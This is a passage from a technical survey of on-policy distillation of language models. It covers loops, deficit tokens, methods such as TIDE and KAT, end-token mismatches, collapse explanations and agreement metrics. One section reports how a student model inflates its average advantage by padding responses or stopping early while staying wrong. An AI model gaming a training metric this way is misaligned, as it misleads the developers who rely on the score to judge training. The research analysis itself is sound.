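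**Deficit tokens** are tokens that the teacher favours and the student almost never writes. Standard on-policy distillation can reward a token only after the student has sampled it, so its average contribution to the signal is

$$\pi_S(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid h)}{\pi_S(a\mid h)},$$

which tends to zero as the student's probability does. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.0002, the student will sample it about once in 5,000 attempts, and its average contribution is only 0.0016. Yu and colleagues looked for positions outside loops where the teacher's top choice wasn't among the student's top 16. These made up 1.3% of such positions, and in 95.5% of them the teacher's choice had less than a 1% chance of appearing in four attempts.

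Their method, TIDE, corrects each kind in its own way and ignores all other positions. For the 20% of positions with the largest excess, it replaces the advantage $A$ with

$$h(A)=2\big(e^{A/2}-1\big).$$

An advantage of −0.1 barely changes, to −0.098, while −10 becomes −1.99, and no penalty can go beyond −2. The formula comes from the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, so the update still moves the student towards the teacher.

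For deficits, TIDE takes the teacher's top 16 tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and scores how poorly the student covers them:

$$d=\sum_{a\in\mathcal S}\bar\pi_T(a)\log\frac{\bar\pi_T(a)}{\pi_S(a)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi_T\|\bar\pi_S)-\log Q.$$

$Q$ is the total probability the student gives to those tokens. If the student gives them the right relative probabilities but only 3% of its total probability, the first term is zero and the second is 3.5. At the 20% of positions with the highest $d$, the student trains directly on the teacher's rescaled probabilities, whether or not it sampled any of those tokens. This has the same bias as training on only the teacher's stored top-$k$ probabilities.

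The two corrections improved different things:

| Training method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| Largest excesses and other mismatches only | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| Largest excesses, with bounded penalties | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Deficit correction only | 18.3% | 13,900 |
| TIDE (both corrections) | 20.3% | 7,300 |

With TIDE, 5.4% of responses lacked a final answer, compared with 65.5% for standard distillation. Reinforcement learning from correct answers, without a teacher, reached 16.3%. For the pair of more similar models, standard distillation already worked, and TIDE raised the score only from 45.7% to 46.7%.

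TIDE probably acts mostly before a loop is established. Yu and colleagues suggest that it restores the tokens the teacher would use to leave a loop, but in their own continuation test the teacher usually stays in the loop. The correction can do more while the teacher still favors tokens that would not continue the repetition.

They also found that looping could increase with little effect on accuracy. When the deficit correction had a quarter of its usual weight, the average response grew to 26,900 tokens and the number of responses without a readable answer rose from 706 to 5,510, but accuracy was almost unchanged, at 20.1%. The extra failures to finish apparently occurred mostly on problems that the student would have got wrong anyway, which fits the finding in *AuXSpec* that loops made the student miss very few problems it would otherwise have solved.

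### Stopping when agreement lasts too long

A student can also make the teacher agree without repeating itself. In the ice-cube puzzle from Thinking Machines Lab, the wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed from the mistaken reasoning before it. Xin, Zhao and colleagues treat such errors and loops as one problem in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). After either one, the teacher predicts a plausible continuation of the flawed text, and the divergence between student and teacher stays low for a long stretch. They call this a low-KL agreement trap.

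Low divergence at a single token proves little, since two good models also agree on routine algebra. Xin and colleagues therefore looked for long stretches of low divergence. They sampled 100 rollouts early in training and 100 near the end, and more than 60% contained at least one. They then compared the gradients from tokens before, during and after the stretch with the main directions in which training had changed the student's weights. Gradients from before the stretch matched those directions best. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because tokens with larger divergence produce larger updates and so help determine those directions.

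*O$^2$PD* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the teacher becomes less useful late in a response. On a set of mathematics problems, the teacher solved 85.8% alone and the student solved 73.8%. The teacher solved fewer when it continued text the student had started, and its accuracy fell further the more of the response the student had written. A teacher that can't recover from the student's text is unlikely to show the student how to do so.

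Xin and colleagues' method, KAT, stops a rollout when agreement lasts too long. It averages the divergence $d_i$ over the last $W=64$ tokens:

$$z_t=\frac1W\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t}d_i.$$

The software records the lowest such average in each of many recent rollouts and sets the threshold at the 70th percentile of those lows. When four windows in a row fall below the threshold, generation stops, and training discards everything from the start of the first of the four. The threshold changes with the recorded lows because a student normally diverges less from its teacher as it learns.

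With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, KAT gave these average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Rollouts used in training | 1.7B student | Average tokens | 4B student | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.0% | 1,013 | 41.6% | 1,947 |
| Stopped at a random point | 19.7% | 682 | 40.6% | 863 |
| Stopped at 1,024 tokens | 19.0% | 730 | 41.1% | 987 |
| Stopped by KAT | 20.1% | 456 | 42.0% | 736 |

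The gains in accuracy are small, and for the smaller student, stopping at random also produced more than half of the gain. The reduction in compute is much clearer, from 12.3 to 5.2 GPU hours of training for the smaller student and from 26.3 to 11.0 for the larger one.

KAT can't distinguish a trap from a long passage of correct, routine working. Its threshold is defined so that about 70% of the recorded rollouts fell below it at some point, so KAT shortens many responses that may contain nothing wrong. Losing such passages does little harm if the student already matches the teacher on them. When Xin and colleagues put the discarded tokens back into training, accuracy on MATH-500 fell, and restoring tokens from after the stretch of agreement lowered it more than restoring tokens from within it.

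In these experiments, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the smaller student from 9.4% to 19.0%, but Yu and colleagues saw no improvement with the same student, teacher and training problems. Xin and colleagues' loss compared the probabilities of 64 tokens at each position, plus the total probability of the rest, while Yu and colleagues scored only the sampled token. The difference in loss may not explain the different results, because the two groups also used different length limits and settings, but the collapse is not inevitable for this pair of models.

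### Padding and cutting short

Developers often report the average advantage per token to show how training is going. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a student can raise this average by changing only the length of its responses.

One way is padding. Suppose a student writes a wrong solution of 200 tokens with an advantage of −0.5 each. The total is −100 and the average is −0.5. If the student then adds 1,800 neutral tokens with an advantage of zero, the total is still −100, but the average is −100/2,000 = −0.05. The score looks ten times better, and the solution is as wrong as before. In general, for a solution of $T_0$ tokens in a response of $T$ tokens,

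$$\bar A=\frac{A_{\text{solution}}}{T}+\frac{T-T_0}{T}\,\bar A_{\text{padding}},$$

where $A_{\text{solution}}$ is the total advantage of the solution. If the padding is neutral, the average approaches zero as the response gets longer. A loop makes ideal padding, because its tokens soon become almost neutral.

A student can also raise its average agreement in the opposite way, by stopping early. Suppose a response opens with 20 tokens, such as "We are given the problem", to which the teacher assigns slightly higher probability than the student does, with an advantage of 0.2 each. The next 180 tokens attempt the solution and have an advantage of −0.3 each. The whole response averages (4 − 54)/200 = −0.25, but the opening alone averages 0.2. A student that stops after the opening gets the higher average because it skips the solution, where it might disagree with the teacher.

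Wang, Wang and colleagues observed both outcomes. When they distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained further with reinforcement learning, into the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, the student's responses grew until they reached the length limit, and accuracy collapsed while the average advantage kept rising. When they distilled a reinforcement-trained 1.7-billion-parameter teacher into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student eventually wrote only extremely short responses, again with a high advantage.

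The arithmetic explains why the average is misleading, but it doesn't fully explain why the student changes its length. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' update, each token has its own advantage, so diluting earlier mistakes doesn't raise a padding token's advantage. If the software divides each response's loss by its length, padding does weaken the correction of those mistakes, because each of the 200 bad tokens then has a tenth of its former weight. That would let bad solutions survive, but something else has to make the student start padding, possibly the positive advantage for continuing a loop.

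### Limiting extreme scores

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried two remedies that limit the influence of tokens with extreme advantages. Clipping sets a fixed maximum and minimum. Log compression shrinks large values gradually:

$$\tilde A=\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\log(1+|A|).$$

With clipping limits of −1 and 1, advantages of −3 and −10 would both become −1, so the student would receive the same penalty for a bad token as for a much worse one. Log compression turns them into −1.39 and −2.40, which preserves their order. It hardly changes small values, such as −0.1, which becomes −0.095.

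The table gives the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with each reinforcement-trained teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Standard | Clipping | Log compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.2% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

Log compression worked better with the smaller teacher, and clipping with the larger one. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger teacher's extreme scores, which they think contain more bias unrelated to correctness. Clipping removes most of that bias, while log compression retains some. A plot of training with the larger teacher also shows shorter responses with clipping than with the standard method. But most of the differences in the table are small, and neither remedy made the stronger teacher more useful to this student than the weaker one.

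Clipping can also make loops worse, depending on which quantity it limits. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) compared matched training runs with and without clipping in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a version of the student itself. The runs used forward KL, and clipping limited each token's term in that divergence instead of the advantage. Students began to repeat themselves equally often in both cases, but with clipping a short repetition was more likely to grow into a loop that lasted to the end of the response. Without clipping, at most 2 of 30 rollouts ended in such a loop at any point in training. This is probably because the teacher's strongest signals early in a loop are for the tokens that would end it, and clipping those signals can leave the student more likely than the teacher to continue the loop.

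## Rival explanations of collapse in on-policy distillation

A looping response has a low divergence, but that doesn't explain why loops dominate some training runs and never appear in others. In 2026, researchers proposed four causes: teacher scores that favour bad text, too much distance between teacher and student, a training signal that covers only one token at each position, and a mismatch in which token the two models use to end a response. Three of the groups studied almost the same pair, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, so their explanations compete directly. The problem also affects larger models. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports sharply rising response length and frequent truncation in the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

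### Teacher scores that favour loops

Cui and colleagues compared this pair with one that trains well, in which the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The loss and the average advantage levelled off smoothly in both runs, so the collapse was not a failure to optimise. The two runs performed very differently on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

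| Run | Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reached length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| | Student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed | Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| | Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| | Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The Qwen3-4B teacher never wrote severely repetitive text, but it gave such text high scores even before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's responses into ten groups by average advantage. With JustRL as the teacher, responses with higher advantages were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, they were longer, more repetitive and almost never correct, and one response in the top group repeated "T 10" 2,043 times.

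A loop can rank above an ordinary solution even when both have negative scores. If the solution averages −0.10 per token and the loop averages −0.001, training lowers the solution's probability more, which makes the loop relatively more likely.

The student then followed these scores closely. Cui and colleagues took the original responses with the highest and lowest 10% of advantages and measured how far apart training had moved the student's log-probabilities for the two groups. This separation reached 0.07 in the successful run and about 26 in the collapsed one.

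If the scores cause the collapse, keeping bad responses out of the update should help. Cui and colleagues set the loss to zero for responses that reached the length limit, and the student recovered from its long, repetitive phase. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, its average accuracy on four competition sets was 13.2%, up from 10.2% with ordinary training, even though only about 10% of the sampled responses still contributed to the loss. The gain was similar with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only half a point with an 8-billion one.

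A warm-up on solutions written by the teacher worked even better. The student never collapsed and reached 16.4%, although it also started from a higher score.

### What successful runs add

Cui and colleagues make a broader claim, that on-policy distillation changes how often a student writes something but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. They tested this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a problem are correct, the estimate is

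$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose a student solves a problem in 2 of 256 attempts before training and in 64 of 256 afterwards. Its pass@1 rises from 0.8% to 25% and its pass@64 from 44% to nearly 100%, but its pass@256 is 100% both times. A gain that shrinks as $k$ grows therefore suggests that training made existing solutions more common.

The two successful runs, with JustRL and a similar teacher called DeepScaleR, followed this pattern. In ten cases, five for each teacher, the trained student had solved an AIME problem that the original student had missed in 256 attempts. Cui and colleagues gave the original student 768 more attempts at each, and it found a correct answer in seven cases. In two others, they found valid solutions that the automatic checker had overlooked. In the last case, the trained student had reached the right number by invalid reasoning,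 so none of the ten cases was a newly solved problem.

They acknowledge that this search was one-sided because only the original student received extra attempts. Its total of 73 solvable problems, compared with 65 and 63 for the trained students, therefore exaggerates the difference. Users also benefit when a model goes from solving a problem once in hundreds of attempts to solving it regularly.

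The result fits the biased-score explanation but doesn't favour it over the others, because a method that scores only sampled tokens can hardly reinforce a solution the student never samples, whatever causes the loops. The result does help explain one part of the collapse, since 4.2% of the untrained student's responses were already severely repetitive.

### Distance between the models

Li and colleagues began with a different puzzle, which was that a better teacher sometimes teaches a student nothing. They measured how close two models were by the overlap ratio,

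$$\text{overlap}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|\mathcal{S}_t\cap\mathcal{T}_t|}{k}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{S}_t$ and $\mathcal{T}_t$ are the student's and teacher's top $k$ tokens at position $t$ of the student's text. If the models share 12 of their top 16 tokens, the overlap is 75%.

When JustRL taught R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student, overlap rose from 72% to 91%, and the student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap to its teacher. When R1's 7-billion-parameter student was the teacher instead, neither overlap nor accuracy improved, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL. Li and colleagues also taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base with either Qwen3-4B or a base model of the same size as Qwen3-4B that they had trained by reinforcement learning. These two teachers had broadly similar scores, but the one Li and colleagues had trained started with a higher overlap and produced the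 better student. Overlap in the two runs later became equal, but the difference in accuracy remained.

Li and colleagues then reversed the direction of teaching, with JustRL as the student and its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL. They conclude that a student adopts its teacher's "thinking pattern", whether or not this improves its answers. Good results therefore require compatible patterns and a teacher that has learned something the student hasn't.

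Good evidence shows that benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing a teacher. That evidence is less informative about repetitive loops, because the runs with the 7-billion-parameter teacher stagnated or lost accuracy, and Li and colleagues do not describe them as repetitive. High overlap also doesn't show that a run is healthy. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) observed high overlap in a student whose text had become repetitive, which they call spurious agreement.

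Zhang and colleagues also studied how distance interferes with learning by comparing the student and teacher on fixed text written by the teacher, so changes in the student's own writing couldn't affect the result. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, gave little probability to the tokens that the teacher, JustRL, favoured. Where the two models disagreed most and the student was confident, training moved the student further from the teacher.

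Shared weights are part of the reason. When an update covered a single position, the sampled token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage. In ordinary training, where one update covers many positions, it did so only about half the time, because corrections at some positions undid those at others.

Li and colleagues saw two runs collapse, both with the well-matched JustRL pair. Of the six response-length limits they tried, 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while the runs with 10,000 and 15,000 collapsed late in training. Overlap dropped and the student's entropy jumped, first at the ends of responses and then at earlier positions. This differs from a loop, in which the student becomes more certain of the next token.

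The teacher's guidance gets worse in long responses. When the JustRL teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, it was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, its lead was 2 points.

### One token at a time

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, attribute the instability to the training signal. Minimising the divergence of whole responses would require each token's credit to include the advantages of all the tokens that follow it. The usual method keeps only the token's own advantage. With $s_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_S(y_t\mid h_t)$, the two updates are

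$$g_{\text{token}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,s_t,\qquad g_{\text{response}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{u=t}^{T}A_u\Big)s_t.$$

The token update is biased because it ignores how a token affects the rest of the response, but it is much less noisy. For a response of $T$ tokens, if every $|A_t|$ is at most $B$ and every $\|s_t\|$ is at most $S$, the norm of the token update is at most $TBS$, so its variance is at most proportional to $T^2$. The response update sums up to $T^2$ products of an $A$ term and an $s$ term, so its variance can grow as $T^4$. Making responses ten times as long can therefore raise the first bound a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold. These are worst cases, but in a small simulation where a student had to move towards a target, crediting all future steps made the updates noisier, and the student often drifted off course.

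Fu and colleagues therefore keep the token-by-token update and look for the fault in how developers compute it. In their runs, a Qwen2.5 student imitated OpenThinker3-7B. Most sampled tokens had negative advantages, so the few positive ones had a large influence. The differences between the models' log-probabilities also became more extreme later in the response. In one rollout the student kept repeating "wait", and the teacher continued to give those tokens a high probability.

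Their repair compares the two models' rescaled probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. The student also samples only from the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of its probability, which keeps it away from very unusual text. A separate fix masks special tokens that the two models write differently, such as the markers around reasoning or at the end of a response.

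| Training method | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 28.2% |
| Sampled token only | 36.4% |
| Sampled token only, special tokens masked | 40.7% |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | 41.7% |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens, special tokens masked | 41.5% |

Masking a few special tokens gave most of the improvement without changing the one-token signal. But the size of this effect is uncertain, because 3.3 of the 4.3 points gained came from one set of 30 problems, where correct answers rose from 3 to 8.

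The repair also combines two changes, the top-32 comparison and restricted sampling. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, the top-32 comparison alone scored 17.7%, below the 20.4% from comparing only the sampled token. Adding restricted sampling raised the score to 23.6%. Li and colleagues found that single-token training did about as well as top-$k$ training with the JustRL pair. A one-token signal can make a difficult pair less stable, but it isn't enough to cause a collapse.

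### Two ways to end a response

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* traces the collapse to a much simpler cause, a mismatch in the tokens that models use to end their output. A base model learns to finish with a special token that marks the end of a document, while a chat model usually finishes with one that marks the end of its turn. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B share a vocabulary that contains both tokens, but each uses a different one.

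Suppose the student has finished a solution and gives the document token a probability of 0.80. The teacher is also likely to end the response there, but it gives the turn token 0.95 and the document token only 0.001. If the student samples the document token, that token's advantage is $\log(0.001/0.80)=-6.7$, so training heavily penalises the student for stopping at the right moment. The student can't learn to use the turn token instead, because it would sample that token only about once in a hundred billion attempts.

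In the experiment, the probability the student assigned to its own end token fell from roughly 0.8 early in training to almost zero, while responses grew to the limit of 7,168 tokens. The researchers compared four fixes.

1. The software accepts either token as the end of a response, but the loss stays the same.
2. The teacher's probability for all end tokens counts towards the student's usual one.
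3. The loss treats all end tokens as a single action, "stop", with their combined probability.
4. The student can sample only one end token, and the teacher's probability for the others counts towards it.

Accepting both tokens changed almost nothing, because the student never wrote the second one and the loss still penalized the first. The other three fixes kept the output length much closer to the teacher's and preserved the student's tendency to stop. In the example above, treating the tokens as one action makes the advantage $\log(0.951/0.80)=0.17$, a small reward for stopping.

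Combining the end tokens also shortened responses in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The two Gemma models list the same end tokens in their settings but tend to use different ones, so a developer who compared only the settings would miss the problem.

Much of the extra text came after a correct solution. In one response the student gave the right answer within 1,094 tokens and then wrote another 7,098, mostly repeating it. This may be why Cui and colleagues' student became slightly more accurate even though nearly all its responses overran.

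The fixes don't prevent every kind of growth in response length. K2-Horizon is a 7-billion-parameter model with public versions from several stages of its training, and the researchers used the final version to teach earlier ones. Students from the later stages already favoured the teacher's end token and remained stable without any fix. The student from the end of pretraining gradually learned that token, but its responses later grew again until almost all reached the length limit. Treating the end tokens as one action in the loss slowed this growth but didn't prevent it.

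The researchers suggest that early growth after a fix may come from the future advantages that the token update ignores. Let $p$ be the student's probability of stopping, and let $C$ be the average divergence still to come after the next token, counting zero if the student stops. Compared with the response update, the token update leaves out an upward push on the stop logit of

$$p\,C\ge 0.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and continuing would add a future divergence of 4, then $C=2$ and the missing push is 1. If $p$ is 0.001, the missing push is only about 0.004. The omission can thus weaken a student's tendency to stop, but it has little further effect once that tendency is gone. The researchers do not explain the late growth in K2-Horizon.

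### How far the explanations conflict

For the Qwen3 pair, the end-token fixes are the most direct evidence. They changed how the loss treated stopping but not the teacher's scores for any other tokens, including those in a loop, yet the responses stayed much shorter. High scores for loops were therefore not enough to cause a collapse in those runs. Such scores might be enough in Cui and colleagues' runs, which used different prompts and a learning rate ten times as high.

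Some of Cui and colleagues' evidence would also fit a disagreement over end tokens. Their warm-up used finished solutions from the teacher, so it probably taught the student to end responses as the teacher does. End tokens may also affect their ranking. Zhang and colleagues examined a batch with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and JustRL as the teacher, in which an end token had an advantage of −22.5. One such token lowers the average advantage of a 1,000-token response by 0.023. A response that never ends doesn't have this penalty, so it ranks higher.

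The success of masking is harder to explain this way. Masking removed the responses that reached the length limit and kept the finished ones, including their heavily penalised end tokens. If those penalties alone had caused the collapse, the student should have kept becoming less likely to stop. It recovered instead, which suggests that training on the long responses also did harm.

The explanations may therefore describe successive stages of one process. Penalties on the end token lengthen the responses, long responses contain more unfamiliar text and loops, and the teacher's scores no longer correct the student in those passages. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view from their own study of end tokens. In the batch described above, that end token accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on one another's updates, so the disagreement could also disturb tokens unrelated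 to stopping.

A comparison of five runs shows that no single cause explains all the failures. The entries for the R1 models assume that models trained on the same kind of data end their responses the same way.

| Student | Teacher | Disagreement over end token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Yes | Overlong, repetitive text |
| K2-Horizon, midtraining | K2-Horizon, final | Little | Stable |
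| K2-Horizon, pretraining | K2-Horizon, final | Removed by the fix | Late growth to the limit |
| R1 student, 1.5B | JustRL, 15,000-token limit | Unlikely | Late collapse with high entropy |
| R1 student, 1.5B | R1 student, 7B | Unlikely | No improvement |

A collapse can therefore occur without a disagreement over end tokens, and some failures to learn don't involve one. Biased scores can't explain every failure either. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter teacher, whose student learned nothing, separated correct from incorrect responses slightly better than JustRL did.

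A few experiments on the Qwen3 pair could separate the causes. One would repeat Cui and colleagues' training with the end tokens treated as one action. If the loops came back, their high scores could cause a collapse on their own. Otherwise, the scores would matter only for a student that had already stopped ending its responses.

Another experiment would test whether the distance between student and teacher causes collapse. It would warm up the student on the teacher's solutions but leave the end token out of the loss, which would bring the models closer without teaching the student how its teacher ends a response. If the student still collapsed, the benefit of an ordinary warm-up would probably come from training on the end token.

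Testing the one-token explanation requires a run that compares student and teacher over the whole vocabulary and leaves the end tokens unaligned. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* gives a reason to expect little improvement from such a run. Under reverse KL, the update to each token depends on the student's probability for it, and here that probability, $10^{-11}$, is too small to matter. The researchers skipped this run because of its cost.

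### Why fresh text prevents one failure and feeds another

Tiapkin and colleagues found that fresh responses prevented teacher hacking, but all of these collapses happened to students that wrote fresh responses throughout training. The two findings concern different properties of the text. In the teacher-hacking experiments, fresh responses helped whether the teacher or the student wrote them, so the benefit came from not training on the same text dozens of times. On-policy distillation also creates feedback, because each update changes the text the student writes for the next one.

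That feedback could do little damage in their experiments. Both models had first trained on the same oracle's responses, which would have given them a common format and way of ending a response. The tasks included summaries and translations, which are short. The collapsed students, by contrast, could write thousands of tokens, and several had never had chat training.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, removed the feedback but kept almost everything else the same. The student wrote all its responses before training began, then trained on these saved responses with the usual loss. Saved responses gave better results than fresh ones for 14 of 17 pairs of models. The advantage tended to be larger for pairs with lower initial overlap (correlation −0.73). When Qwen3-4B learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, with an initial overlap of 62.5%, average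 accuracy was 57.4% with saved responses and 44.9% with fresh ones. For a pair with an overlap of 89.3%, both methods reached 74.1%.

Distance therefore seems to determine how dangerous the feedback is, even if distance alone doesn't produce loops. The student's own writing still matters, because the teacher's saved responses gave worse results than the student's.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a warm-up on the teacher's text lowered the final score of students trained on saved responses, although it slightly raised the overlap. Their students had already had chat training, so this result fits the idea that a warm-up helps base models partly by teaching them to end a response, which chat models can already do.

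Training on saved text could in principle reintroduce teacher hacking, although a run of only a few passes through the data may end before the hacking starts. Zhao and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy, which wouldn't necessarily reveal teacher hacking.

Training three copies of a poorly matched student could separate the effects of repeated data from those of feedback. One would train on saved responses, one on new responses from a frozen copy of the original student, and one on its own current responses. The frozen copy's text is always new, but training doesn't change the model that generates it. If only the student that trains on its current responses collapses, feedback is the cause. If the student with saved responses ends up further from an oracle than the one with the frozen copy, repetition has harmed it.

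## Testing the match from behaviour

In many of these runs, the agreement score improved while the student repeated itself, padded its answers or stopped early. Anyone who can run both models on chosen inputs can detect most such failures without looking inside either model. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most laborious, and each detects something that the earlier ones miss.

### Comparing with trivial predictors

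An agreement rate means little until the tester knows what a predictor without the relevant skill would score. Useful baselines include always giving the teacher's most frequent output, repeating the previous action, and looking up the last few words in a table of phrases. A control student with an unrelated teacher, like the ones Stanton and colleagues trained, is a more demanding baseline. If the best baseline agrees with the teacher at a rate $b$ and the student at a rate $a$, the student closes this share of the remaining gap:

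$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

Of the two invented language-model students described earlier, the one that only looks up phrases agreed with its teacher on 78% of tokens, and the one that also computes agreed on 93%. With a phrase table as the baseline, $b$ is 0.78, so the lookup student closes none of the gap between the baseline and perfect agreement, and the other closes 0.15/0.22 = 0.68 of it. Lanzillotta and colleagues instead report the difference $a-b$, which would be 15 points for the better student. The share of the gap closed also depends on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement, since the same 15 points above a baseline of 85% would be a perfect match.

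This test exposes only the shortcuts that the tester thought to include as baselines. It can also penalise a good student. In the braking example, repeating the expert's previous action matched 99.8% of frames, so the student that watched the road has a share of (0.99 − 0.998)/0.002 = −4, although it was the better driver. When the share is low, the tester should therefore examine the few cases where the baseline fails, which here are the 20 frames in which the expert's action changes.

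### Correcting for chance

Two models that both favour common outputs will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers first used to compare human raters, corrects for this. Let $P_T(y)$ and $P_S(y)$ be how often the teacher and student choose output $y$ over the whole test set, and let $p_o$ be their observed agreement. Then

$$p_e=\sum_y P_T(y)\,P_S(y),\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

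A kappa of 0 means two models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The student that answers "complaint" to every email agrees with its teacher 70% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 70% (1 × 0.70), so its kappa is 0.

Suppose chance agreement is 0.40 for both language-model students. Their kappas are then (0.78 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.63 and (0.93 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.88. The lookup student's 0.63 still looks fairly good, even though that student did no better than the phrase table. Kappa corrects for how common each output is overall, but not for how easily the last few words predict it.

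*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) considers a student that copies the teacher's answer with probability $c$ and otherwise guesses, choosing each output as often as the teacher does overall. The paper proves that kappa then equals $c$. The lookup student has learned only which words usually follow which, but this result makes its kappa of 0.63 easy to misread as meaning that it has learned 63% of what its teacher does.

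The remedy is to report results separately for common and rare outputs, and for easy and hard positions. On the fifth of tokens that need computation, one student agrees with the teacher 10% of the time and the other 85%. If chance agreement on those tokens is 0.05, the first has a kappa of 0.05 and the second 0.84. The tester should define the hard positions without looking at the student's results, for example as those where the phrase table is wrong, because any student would score badly on positions chosen for its own errors.

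### Checking the teacher's mistakes

The teacher's mistakes are more informative than its correct answers, since a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which records only whether each model was right or wrong on each question. If the two models have accuracies $p_T$ and $p_S$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

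$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_Tp_S+(1-p_T)(1-p_S).$$

Error consistency is $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$, where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share. This is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong, rather than to the answers themselves.

Suppose the teacher is right on 90% of questions and the student on 80%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the student is wrong everywhere the teacher is, the observed share is 0.90 and error consistency is 0.62. If the two are never wrong on the same question, the observed share is 0.70 and error consistency is −0.15. Error consistency stays below 1 in the first case because the student also makes mistakes of its own. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing questions that the reference model gets right half the time, because in their model of copying, error consistency then equals the share of copied responses,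 whatever the student's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33, while people and the network ResNet-50 had 0.07. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. High error consistency wouldn't have proved a shared strategy, because different procedures can give the same outputs, as the sorting methods Quicksort and Mergesort do.

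Error consistency also has two faults that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to correct. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and, like top-1 agreement, it ignores how confident the models are. Their own measure, CAPA, is for multiple-choice questions and uses the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer:

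$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac1N\sum_x\sum_o p_T(o\mid x)\,p_S(o\mid x),$$

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_T\,\bar p_S+(1-\bar p_T)(1-\bar p_S)\cdot\frac1N\sum_x\frac{1}{m_x-1}.$$

Here $\bar p_T$ and $\bar p_S$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, $N$ is the number of questions, and $m_x$ is the number of options for question $x$. CAPA then combines the two quantities as error consistency does.

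Suppose both models answer four-option questions with full confidence and get the same 20% wrong. Error consistency is 1 whichever wrong answers they choose. For CAPA, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. CAPA is therefore 1 if the models always choose the same wrong answer, and (0.80 − 0.653)/0.347 = 0.42 if they never do.

When CAPA is used to test distillation, an exact copy of an uncertain teacher can get a low score. Suppose the teacher assigns probability 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question. For a perfect copy, $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. The tester should therefore compare the student's score with the score the teacher gets against itself. If the teacher's own score is close to zero, CAPA can't distinguish good copies from bad ones on those questions.

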